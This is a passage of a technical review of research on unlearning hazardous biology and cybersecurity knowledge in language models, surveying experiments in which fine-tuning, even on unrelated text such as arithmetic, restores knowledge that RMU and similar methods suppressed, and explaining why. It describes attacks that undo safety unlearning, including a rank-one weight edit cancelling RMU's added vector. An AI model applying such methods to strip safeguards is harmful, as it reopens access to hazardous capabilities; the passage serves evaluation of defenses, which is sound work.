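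The first designer also wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking", Zou and colleagues' term for their related method, might fit better. Arditi instead grouped unlearning with circuit breaking, saying that both interfere with the model's ability to produce the harmful content. He described refusal as a classifier in front of the model, which a jailbreak can fool.

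RMU reacts to hazardous words much as a classifier would, then disrupts the computation that would produce the answer. Its designers are right that a customer who can only send prompts cannot remove a vector from the activations. That supports using RMU behind an interface, but it does not support the Center for AI Safety's original description of unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge from the model altogether.

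## Recovery after fine-tuning on the forgotten subject

Unlike directional ablation, fine-tuning doesn't require an attacker to find the added vector first. They can collect texts on the forgotten subject and train the model on them. Li and colleagues tested this on RMU, their own method, by unlearning Mistral-7B and then fine-tuning it on the cybersecurity forget set until the training loss levelled off. They chose Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, because Zephyr's chat training made it hard to fine-tune on raw text. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered, and they concluded that RMU does not reduce the risks from published weights.

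The recovery appears in a chart without exact accuracies, so the share of lost accuracy that returned can't be calculated. The chart also dates from the paper's first release, when the method was still CUT. The result probably applies to RMU too, since both methods work by increasing the magnitude of activations, and later tests of RMU agree with it.

The fine-tuning texts covered the same field as the questions, so the model may have learned the answers from them, and the experiment can't show whether the facts had stayed in the weights after unlearning. This may not matter to someone worried about published weights, because an attacker ends up with a capable model either way.

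### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed their held-out relearning test to check whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They unlearn a set of facts and split it at random into two parts, T and V. An attacker with access to the unlearned weights and T retrains the model on T, then uses it to answer questions about V. If the facts in T contain almost no information about those in V, correct answers about V must come from knowledge that was still in the weights after unlearning.

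A developer would want the unlearning method U* that leaves the best possible attacker with the lowest accuracy:

U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[accuracy on V after the attack, given T and U(θ)]

Here θ is the original weights, U removes both T and V, and E averages over different ways of splitting the facts. Retraining on T is only one possible attack, so it gives a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

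Earlier relearning tests measured how many steps or examples a model needed to regain its accuracy. Deeb and Roger argue that these counts are hard to interpret without a reliable baseline. They retrain the model on facts that are independent of the ones they test, so they can also use hundreds of examples without teaching it the test answers.

The test depends on finding facts that say little about one another. WMDP itself does not qualify, because some of its questions are near copies. For example, two of them ask about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, and questions that were too similar to others. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They used four datasets:

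| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | When major events of the 20th century happened | Original training |
| MMLU | School and professional subjects, grouped into ten categories with little in common | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning before the experiment |

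Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions. The attacker fine-tuned the model on four groups (T, 628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (V). For MMLU, each group was a whole category, so the attacker never trained on the category used for testing.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. For unlearning, they used plain statements such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", and for retraining and testing, they used four-choice questions. Besides RMU, they tested gradient difference, which raises the training loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, they chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain questions by at most 5%.

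### What came back

RMU and gradient difference considerably lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level for every method on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, with a recovery rate of at least 88% in each case.

That figure is the ratio defined earlier, so it is higher than the recovered share would be. Suppose the original model scores 65% both before and after retraining, and unlearning takes it down to 25%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 57%, and the recovered share is

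(57 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 80%

RMU's accuracies appear only in charts, so the exact share it recovered is not available. Deeb and Roger also retrained the Zephyr-7B version that Li and colleagues had released, and most of its lost accuracy on WMDP-Deduped returned. On the Years dataset, they lowered RMU's retain weight from 1,000 to zero, which makes unlearning stronger. Even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years. So the need to protect other knowledge does not explain why RMU leaves the facts in place.

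For the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. A model that knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning and only guessed afterward would have a rate of about 25%, so the models unlearned with those two methods recovered little. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. They therefore warn against testing unlearning only on facts that the model has just been taught, because this can make a method look better than it is.

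### What a correct answer about V proves

The argument can be written in the notation used earlier, where Y is the answer to a question in V. Let R be the model after retraining. The attacker computes R from the unlearned weights U(θ), the facts in T and some random numbers. No computation can add information about Y that its inputs lack, so

I(R; Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y) + I(T; Y | U(θ))

The first term on the right is the information the unlearned weights contain about the answer, and the second is the information T adds once those weights are known. If unlearning removed the fact and T is unrelated to it, both terms are zero and the retrained model can only guess. If accuracy on V is well above guessing, at least one term must be positive. The choice of facts is meant to keep the second term small.

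One could dispute that it is small. For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger checked this by taking a model that had never seen them and training it on T. Its accuracy on V reached at most 31.2%, about six points above guessing. The other datasets are hard to check this way because doing so would require a copy of Llama 3 that had never read about the events or subjects they cover. Kaleem's experiment on small models, described earlier, did include models that had never been taught the facts, and the RMU model regained held-out facts much faster than those models could learn them.

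A small flaw in the data can also change the outcome. In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the birthdays. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays in models unlearned with gradient difference or by training on wrong answers.

The model may also learn test-taking strategies from T. For example, 628 questions may be enough to teach it to pick the longest option, which often works on WMDP biology. This could explain part of the rise on WMDP-Deduped, but not the rise on Years, where all four options are years.

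Deeb and Roger's method of selecting results adds a smaller upward bias. They tried six learning rates, with six passes over the data for each, and reported the highest accuracy on V. However, a recovery rate compares two models that were both retrained. With two runs of 157 questions, chance alone can also move a result by about 5.5 points.

None of these objections seems large enough to explain recovery close to the original level on three datasets. A lack of recovery would be harder to interpret, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not help with V even though every fact was still there. To see whether the test could detect well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly contained them. They taught a model the birthdays with its upper half frozen, then unlearned some of them with its lower half frozen. The retain set consisted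 of other birthdays, so unlearning had to suppress some people's birth years but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining, about the same as the 82% on the retain set.

Deeb and Roger also point out that safety may not require removing the knowledge if it is hard enough to recover. In that case, someone has to measure how hard recovery is.

### Why one learning rate can mislead

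One such measure is the number of training steps an attacker needs, but this depends heavily on the learning rate. A simple example shows why. Suppose a single weight is a distance x from its best value, and the loss is ½Lx², where L is the curvature, or how steeply the loss bends. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηL)x, so after n steps the remaining distance is

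(1 − ηL)ⁿ · x

After 100 steps, 37% of the distance remains if ηL is 0.01, and less than 1% remains if ηL is 0.05. If ηL is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training fails.

A defense that made L five times smaller would turn the second case into the first and look very effective at the original learning rate, but the attacker could cancel the effect by making η five times larger. The same problem arises with language models, although they have many weights and attackers usually use more elaborate optimizers. A defense tested at only one learning rate may look durable just because that rate is a poor choice for the attacker.

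In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WMDP biology data at five learning rates and counted the steps until accuracy passed 60%. The table shows results for four of the rates, averaged over three runs. Where a model did not pass 60% on average, the table gives its accuracy after 510 steps.

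| Model | Accuracy at the start | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

TAR shows most clearly the danger of testing only one learning rate. At the lowest rate, 510 steps raised its accuracy by less than two points, a recovered share of 9%, which would make the defense look nearly permanent. At five times that rate, accuracy passed 60% in about 126 steps.

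RMU also seems to hold out at the lowest rate, but only because of where the threshold is. The original model starts at 48.2%, so an RMU model at 55.8% has already overtaken it. Its recovered share is

(55.8 − 25.9) / (48.2 − 25.9) ≈ 134%

A share above 100% means the training did more than restore what RMU had removed. It may have taught the model new facts, or just how to answer questions in this format. The original model also needs some training to reach 60%, so the number of extra steps the RMU model needs is a better measure of RMU's effect. At the four higher rates, including one not shown in the table, the attacker needed 10 to 13 more steps with the RMU model than with the original.

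Rosati and colleagues also tested a model from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* that was trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out, which makes it close to a model that never learned the subject. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the filtered model needed 126 steps to pass 60%, more than five times as many as the RMU model, even though it started 15 points higher. At 10⁻⁵, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while the RMU model passed 60% in 30 steps. The gap is consistent with the RMU model regaining access to facts and the filtered model learning them. However, the filtered model is not a version of Llama, and its unfiltered counterpart only starts to learn effectively at around 10⁻⁵, so the comparison at the higher rate is fairer.

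Deeb and Roger also recovered the accuracy that RepNoise had removed in their held-out test. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did, but only after they tried many more learning rates and training lengths than for the other methods.

### Recovery with a small fixed budget

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used the same low-compute attack on every model. They trained a rank-16 adapter on 50 documents from the forget set, making five passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. This takes about 65 steps if each document counts as one training example.

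The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, and the shares are calculated from those accuracies. The last column is accuracy on the MMLU subjects not close to the forget set. The original model scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on those MMLU subjects. DPO and NPO are forms of preference optimization, and gradient ascent raises the training loss on hazardous text.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share | Other subjects after unlearning |
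|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 99% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 97% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 98% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 100% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0% | 26.8% |

RMU's cybersecurity accuracy likewise rose from 25.9% to 44.1%, compared with 44.2% for the original model. Averaged over both subjects, the recovered share was also about 99% for Llama-3.2-3B and Zephyr-7B.

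Ataee and Triantafillou report the gain in accuracy rather than the share of lost accuracy recovered. Averaged over both subjects, the gain was 6 points for DPO and 27 for RMU, which makes DPO look about five times as resistant. But DPO had lowered accuracy only a little, and all of that loss was recovered. Ataee and Triantafillou also find that the more a method changes the model's sensitivity to hazardous text, the more accuracy the model tends to gain in relearning. Much of this correlation may only reflect that models that lost less accuracy had less to regain.

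A model can appear to resist relearning in such a test because unlearning failed or because it damaged the whole model. RMU did not work on Qwen3-32B, whose biology accuracy was 81.5% before unlearning and 83.0% afterward. Relearning had nothing to restore, so it changed average accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The model unlearned with gradient ascent kept its low score because it was so badly damaged that it did little better than guessing on other subjects too. Even that does not prove that the facts were gone, since Deeb and Roger found that retraining often restored accuracy in models unlearned without any retain loss. A larger training budget or another learning rate might have worked here.

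Since the attack used texts from the forget set, the RMU model could have learned the answers from them, but results from the other models in the experiment make this unlikely. Two methods, ATU and RSV, had left Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged. The same training on 50 documents changed the average accuracy of the resulting models by less than half a point, even though they still got about 30% of the biology questions wrong and so had plenty left to learn. The RMU model gained about 465 correct biology answers from this training and ended just below the original accuracy, so it almost certainly regained access to knowledge it already had.

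Nearby subjects recovered as well. The RMU model's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 77.5% on harmless biology questions and from 50% to 75% on computer security, both matching the original model's scores. The accuracies move in steps of 2.5 and 5 points, so there can't have been many questions. Still, the recovery is consistent with the attack having switched off a disturbance that had spread beyond the hazardous material.

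The attack may have been easier than it would have been against the original RMU. Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU through rank-16 adapters in every layer, instead of changing the full MLP weights in three layers. If unlearning adds BA to a weight matrix, an attacker with an adapter of the same rank in the same place can add −BA and cancel it exactly. A rank-16 adapter generally can't cancel a full weight change exactly. Their version also lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy by nine points, compared with one point for Li and colleagues' version.

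They tried only one learning rate. The attack succeeded, so one is enough to show that RMU is weak, but showing that another method is durable would require testing more learning rates.

### Comparing results from different studies

Starting accuracy can distort comparisons even within one study, so Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, started every method from about 40% WMDP accuracy. All the methods recovered in short relearning runs, but their own method, LOCUS, generally recovered more slowly. For relearning with adapters, they trained at rank 8 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for 200 steps, measuring accuracy every 20 steps.

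Das and Roy's results include a baseline labeled only "representation-based", which may or may not be RMU, so they do not provide a recovery curve for RMU. RMU also usually pushes accuracy well below 40%, so matching the methods' starting accuracy would test a weaker version of RMU than the one people use. And because Das and Roy gave all methods the same recovery settings, slower recovery with LOCUS could be partly due to a learning rate that suited it less well.

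Across studies, even the recovered share can mislead. The table collects the RMU results that allow one to be calculated.

| Study and test | Original | After RMU | After fine-tuning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataee and Triantafillou, biology | 69.8% | 32.9% | 69.4% | 99% |
| Ataee and Triantafillou, cybersecurity | 44.2% | 25.9% | 44.1% | 99% |
| Rosati and colleagues, biology, 510 steps at 10⁻⁶ | 48.2% | 25.9% | 55.8% | 134% |
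| Rosati and colleagues, biology, about 40 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.2% | 25.9% | 62.5% | 164% |

Both studies used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but their original biology accuracies differ by more than 20 points, so the prompts, the exact model or the choice of questions must have differed. The higher shares in the last two rows therefore don't mean this attack was stronger, because they are based on an unusually low original score. Rosati and colleagues also stopped each run once it passed 60%, so 62.5% is not the most the attack could have reached. Deeb and Roger's 88% does not belong in the table because it uses a different formula and covers several methods and datasets.

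## Recovery after fine-tuning on a few examples or on unrelated text

An attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous biology papers may be teaching the model some of the answers. Researchers can rule this out by fine-tuning on so few texts that most of the answers could not be in them, or on texts about another subject, such as arithmetic. If a model regains knowledge of virology after fine-tuning on arithmetic, that knowledge was already in its weights.

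Accuracy can still rise without the model recovering any facts. A model that regains only the ability to compare the four options could go from 28% to 46% by always picking the longest one, so a return to 60% or 70% is much better evidence of hidden knowledge than a return to 45%.

### A handful of biology papers

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B on 5 to 1,000 texts. The texts came from the hazardous biology papers in the forget set, from Wikipedia, or from general biology papers that Li and colleagues collected but did not use to train RMU. Łucki and colleagues call these general papers the retain set, although RMU's own retain set was Wikitext. The ten "unrelated" examples in their headline recovery result came from these general papers, so they were still about biology but avoided the benchmark's topics.

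The adapters had rank 128 in every layer and were trained for three passes over the texts. In a model of this size, such an adapter has roughly 340 million weights, enough to store many new facts, so the argument that the model learned nothing new depends on how little text it was trained on. Training on ten texts of at most 1,024 tokens each raised biology accuracy from 29.9% to 61.6%, a gain of about 40 correct answers per text.

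Fine-tuning on five of the hazardous texts, which were only abstracts, raised accuracy to 62.4%. If this gain came from new learning, each abstract would have had to supply the answers to about 80 questions.

For comparison, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned two other copies of Zephyr-7B, one trained for refusal using direct preference optimization (DPO) and one unlearned using negative preference optimization (NPO) and a retain loss. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy, with recovered shares in brackets. The original model scored 64.4%, or 63.5% when the questions were formatted as a chat.

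| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Ten general biology papers | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
| Five hazardous texts | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Chat format, before fine-tuning | 31.7% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Chat format, five hazardous texts | 60.3% (90%) | 47.6% (49%) | 60.7% (92%) |

In the ordinary format, RMU was the easiest of the three to undo, easier even than DPO, the refusal training that unlearning was supposed to improve on. The difference between RMU and DPO disappears in the chat format. The models also trained on different texts: articles for RMU, and multiple-choice questions made from similar material for NPO and DPO. Practice with the benchmark's format should have helped NPO and DPO, so it does not explain why they recovered less.

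NPO resisted fine-tuning best in both formats, which Łucki and colleagues see as a sign of deeper unlearning. However, NPO had also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, so it may have removed some general ability as well. Fine-tuning on a thousand general biology papers restored all three models to full accuracy, so NPO seems to have made the knowledge slower to recover without removing it.

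On cybersecurity, fine-tuning with five hazardous texts raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.7%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. This recovered 94% of the drop caused by unlearning, the same share as on biology.

### Web pages and encyclopedia articles

General biology papers could still contain information that helps on the benchmark. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) fine-tuned on less related text: OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web pages. They tested RMU and LLMU, the older method based on gradient ascent, on two models. The table shows their results on WMDP biology.

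| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After 1,000 steps on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |

In most cases, 100 steps were enough for full recovery. Cybersecurity accuracy also recovered, rising from 10.6% to 41.1% in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, compared with 42.0% originally.

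The scores after unlearning are below 25% because Doshi and Cooper Stickland counted any output other than an option letter as wrong. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B gave a letter for only about 37% of the biology questions, and 39% of those letters were correct. Part of the gain after fine-tuning therefore comes from the model giving a letter more often. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the model ended within a percentage point of the original under the same rule. It recovered 99% of the lost accuracy, whether the loss is measured from 14.6% or from the 25% expected from guessing.

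They also used RMU to remove biology as a whole from Zephyr-7B, with Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set. Accuracy on the biology subjects in MMLU fell from 64.6% to 9.7%. Fine-tuning on web pages then raised it to 59.9%, recovering 91% of the lost accuracy.

These experiments also show that a failed prompt attack is weak evidence that a model has lost the targeted knowledge. Doshi and Cooper Stickland rephrased the WMDP questions, translated them and put solved examples before them. None of these changes drew useful answers from the RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed below 35%. But the model still had the facts, since training on web pages restored them.

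McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on Wikitext, updating all the weights for 200 steps with eight passages per step. The RMU version's biology score, which unlearning had lowered from 64.3% to 30.4%, returned to the original model's level. So did the score of a version unlearned with ELM, a method that steers a model toward harmless but coherent text.

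Of the three methods, McKinney and colleagues' own, K-FADE, best withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. It lowers the probability of hazardous text in a few large steps, each calculated to change the model's output on the retain set as little as possible. But fine-tuning on general biology papers largely undid K-FADE's unlearning too, and they conclude that none of the three methods withstands fine-tuning.

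### Grade-school mathematics

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, contains essentially no biology, whereas web pages and encyclopedias contain some. The researcher who tested ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also fine-tuned six unlearned versions of that model on GSM8K. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. The recovered shares in the table are calculated from the accuracies.

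| Method | WMDP biology | Recovered share | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 92% | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU variant (ILU) | 34.0 → 57.8 | 61% | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 48% | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO variant (ILU) | 27.2 → 44.3 | 37% | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 35.2 → 40.4 | 14% | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 59% | 24.9 → 54.7 |

The RMU result is about the clearest evidence available that the method hides knowledge, because fine-tuning on mathematics problems cannot teach a model virology, and comparing the lengths of the answer options would not get it to 69.5%. RMU recovered more than the other methods, as it had in the ordinary format with Zephyr-7B.

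The smaller gains are harder to interpret. The two NPO models ended at 49% and 44%, close to what a model can reach from the answer options alone. Both also wrote incoherent text, so they may have become better at choosing the right letter without becoming able to use the facts. The researcher checked free-text answers after this fine-tuning and found the same mixture of sound and contradictory explanations as after ablation, but the sample was smaller and the researcher knew which model had written each answer.

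### What the controls rule out

Giving the original model the same training helps to separate recovered knowledge from other effects of fine-tuning. If both models gain ten points, the training has taught them both something, perhaps only how to answer in the right format. McKinney and colleagues ran this control, as did the researcher who used GSM8K.

Neither Łucki and colleagues nor Doshi and Cooper Stickland report such a run. This matters little for interpreting RMU's large gains, because nearly all the RMU models stopped at or just below the original accuracy. One would expect that if training had restored old knowledge, whereas new knowledge could have raised accuracy above the original. The exception is Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on web pages, which finished up to one point above the original, but a slight improvement in handling the question format could account for that.

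The other comparison, MMLU accuracy before and after fine-tuning, shows that a general improvement cannot explain the gains in biology accuracy. Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on five hazardous texts raised the RMU model's biology accuracy by 32.5 points but its MMLU accuracy by only 0.9. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points with the ten general biology papers, and by 3.3 points in the GSM8K experiment, where biology accuracy rose by 41.4.

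The model unlearned with gradient difference shows why this check is needed. Unlearning had damaged it so badly that it was guessing on MMLU, and GSM8K training raised its MMLU and biology scores by similar amounts. The researcher therefore treats its biology gain as confounded, which it is as a measure of selective unlearning, because the method had suppressed everything at once. But the mathematics problems could not have taught biology to this model or to the RMU model. At least some of this model's biology knowledge had probably survived unlearning along with its other knowledge, although guessing from the options could account for much of its 54.1%.

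### Text related to the forgotten facts

Hu, Fu and colleagues (*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, 2025) tested how closely related the training text must be to restore what the model forgot. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same topics and had a language model write paragraphs of general knowledge from those articles. None of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. They then gave the unlearned models 70 questions without the four answer options, and GPT-4 rated the written answers from 1 to 10.

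GPT-4 gave the original Zephyr-7B's answers an average score of 5.9. Five unlearning methods that train a model's outputs, including gradient ascent and NPO, had lowered the average to between 1.1 and 2.2. Fine-tuning on the paragraphs raised it to between 5.0 and 6.2. Because GPT-4 judged general quality and relevance, some of the increase may only mean that the models were writing coherently again.

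Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then made it forget the excerpt. After fine-tuning on general facts about the characters, the model could again complete passages from the book, although nobody could reconstruct the exact wording from those facts. On a scale where 1 means identical text, its completions scored 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 0.78 after fine-tuning. With the other four unlearning methods, scores recovered to between 0.44 and 0.72. However, the model had memorized the text only recently, through fine-tuning, as was the case with the invented birthdays in Deeb and Roger's test.

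To study relatedness directly, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" sometimes appeared side by side. After making it forget the lists, they fine-tuned it on passages that stopped at "Anthony" and checked whether it would produce "Mark" next. When the pair had appeared seven times, 17 training steps brought "Mark" back in every test. With three appearances the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero. Fine-tuning on less related text recovered the pair less often, in 20% of tests with lists of women's names and 9% with gibberish.

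Relatedness clearly helped in this case, whereas unrelated web pages were enough to restore WMDP knowledge, even after gradient ascent with LLMU. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, since Doshi and Cooper Stickland trained for 100 to 1,000 steps. The tasks also differ. Producing a particular name in response to another depends on a single association, while WMDP accuracy can rise if anything restores access to the subject as a whole.

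In separate tests of RMU, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning easily restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions on the forgotten subject, but not its ability to complete sentences about it. Fine-tuning also worked much better when the attacker knew which layer RMU had changed. High WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning therefore shows that the facts are in the weights, but not that the model can readily write them out.

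### Models that did not recover

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their own unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on up to 1,000 samples, using the same adapter settings as Łucki and colleagues. They report that hazardous texts and general biology papers fully restored the lost knowledge, but Wikipedia text did not restore it.

The detailed results are for five hazardous texts. Each model in the table learned to add a different vector to its activations on hazardous text. The original model scored 63.9% on biology.

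| Added vector | WMDP biology after unlearning | After five biology texts | After five cybersecurity texts | MMLU before → after the biology texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 55.9 → 57.5 |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% | 54.9 → 47.4 |
| Negative to positive | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 54.8 → 56.3 |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% | 51.7 → 57.6 |

The random-vector model recovered 87% of its lost accuracy after fine-tuning on five biology texts, almost as much as RMU had. The concept-vector models recovered much less. Removing the added vector from their activations brought all four models back to about 63% accuracy, so they had not lost the facts. Fine-tuning on five texts at one learning rate was a weak attack on them. In the truthfulness model, it also lowered MMLU accuracy by more than seven points, and this general damage could have hidden some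 of the recovery.

Something about the concept directions must have made these models harder to restore with so few examples, but Dang and colleagues' results do not show what it was. The type of target does not seem to explain the resistance. These models add a vector to the original activation, while RMU replaces the activation, but keeping the original should make recovery easier because canceling the added vector would be enough. The random-vector model also used addition, and it recovered quickly.

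In the cybersecurity column, five texts about hacking restored 84% of the lost biology accuracy in the random-vector model, although they contained no virology. This complicates the claim that unrelated text does not restore accuracy. Unlearning had trained the model to disturb its activations on both hacking and biology texts, but to leave them unchanged on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on more Wikipedia text may therefore have done little to make the adapter remove the disturbance.

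That explanation fits RMU less well. RMU also protected activations on Wikitext, yet McKinney and colleagues restored the RMU model by fine-tuning on either Wikitext or GSM8K. It could matter that their attack updated all the weights instead of training an adapter, or that the added vector had a length between 14 and 23 for these concepts but 6.5 in the released RMU model. Dang and colleagues did not run their Wikipedia attack on RMU. Running it on both RMU and an added random vector of the same length would show whether the target or the attack accounts for the disagreement.

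## Why the scrambling is easy to reverse

Fine-tuning an RMU model on ten biology papers, a collection of web pages or a set of arithmetic problems can restore most of what it lost. This may be because RMU makes only a small, simple change to the weights. It may also be because almost any further training reverses the shift RMU causes in the activations.

### Blocking one direction takes very few weights

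Most of RMU's effect on hazardous text comes from one vector that the three edited MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Each block computes its output by multiplying its neurons' activations x by an output matrix W. To stop the block from writing along a unit vector û, one can replace W with

W′ = W − û(ûᵀW)

The output then has no component along û, because

ûᵀW′x = ûᵀWx − (ûᵀû)(ûᵀWx) = 0

The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, so a rank-one adapter can express it exactly, with B = −û and A = ûᵀW. In Zephyr-7B, W has about 59 million entries and this adapter has 18,432. Blocking one direction in all three edited layers takes about 55,000 numbers, and blocking separate vectors for biology and cybersecurity takes twice as many.

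The length of the added vector does not affect this edit. That fits the relearning test by Ataee and Triantafillou, in which models unlearned with Adaptive RMU recovered almost as fully as those unlearned with RMU, even though Adaptive RMU usually uses a longer target.

This algebraic argument shows that a tiny repair exists if a single direction carries most of the disturbance, as directional ablation suggests, but it does not show that fine-tuning finds this repair. The adapters in the relearning experiments had ranks of 16 and 128, so they could have made much larger changes. The repair only stops three blocks from writing along û, including anything useful they originally wrote there, so it does not restore the original weights.

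Łucki and colleagues provide some experimental support. They estimated how much each weight mattered for hazardous text and for MMLU, then removed the weights that mattered only for hazardous text. In the RMU model, these were 0.9% of all weights. Removing them raised biology accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%, recovering 70% of the accuracy lost to unlearning, and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point. In the NPO model, the same procedure removed 2.0% of the weights and recovered only 31%. RMU's effect therefore depends on relatively few weights, though 0.9% of this model is still about 65 million, over a thousand times more than the rank-one edits need.

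### How far the weights move, and where

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) generalize this explanation in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. If unlearning changes the weights of several layers, the effect on the output is roughly the sum of each change's own effect, plus the joint effects of pairs, triples and so on. The number of pairs grows from three when three layers are edited to 496 when 32 are. Xu and colleagues argue that relearning can reverse small or local changes because their joint effects are negligible, while large changes across many layers add up to lasting damage.

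Their experiments show that unlearning that lasts can also destroy what the model was meant to keep. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B forget 100 batches of text in turn, then fine-tuned it on the same texts. With a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1% after unlearning and returned to 80.0% after fine-tuning. With a learning rate six times higher, the forgetting was permanent because the model was ruined. Accuracy on the forget set fell to zero and returned only to 2.1%, and accuracy on the retain set stayed near zero too.

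One variant, which updated only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten text, did better. Its accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised this to only 31.5%. Retain accuracy ended at 53.5%, down from 65.5% originally. The fine-tuning attack was deliberately weak, and in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Still, the result suggests that a selective change can be harder to undo than a large one. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise argues that the total distance between the old and new weights is a poor guide to durability. It proposes that unlearning should change the weights that matter for the forget set while avoiding those that matter for the retain set.

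### Why unrelated text can find the repair

The existence of a small repair cannot fully explain why the scrambling is easy to reverse, because someone who fine-tunes an RMU model on arithmetic is not looking for û. The way training on one text changes a model's behavior on another may also be part of the explanation.

Suppose a token gives a weight matrix the input a, and the training loss has gradient g with respect to the matrix's output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by −η·g·aᵀ. For a token in some other text, with input a′, the output then changes by

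−η(a·a′)g

Training on arithmetic can therefore weaken the added vector on virology text if the inputs a and a′ overlap and g has a component along û. The second condition requires that some of the added vector also appears in the activations on arithmetic text and worsens the model's predictions there.

There is good evidence that a layer's inputs for different facts overlap, and that most of each input is not specific to its fact. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compared the weight updates that different sentences produce in a small Llama model. By their measure, unlearning that the capital of France is Paris disrupts the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as strongly as it disrupts the Paris fact itself. For less similar facts, such as that salt contains sodium, the figure is about 10%.

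The evidence for a leak is less direct. RMU lowers accuracy in introductory virology and on harmless questions that mention SARS-CoV-2, so the vector appears outside the forget set. It is unknown whether enough of it appears in arithmetic problems. Comparing û with the gradients that these problems produce in an RMU model would answer this.

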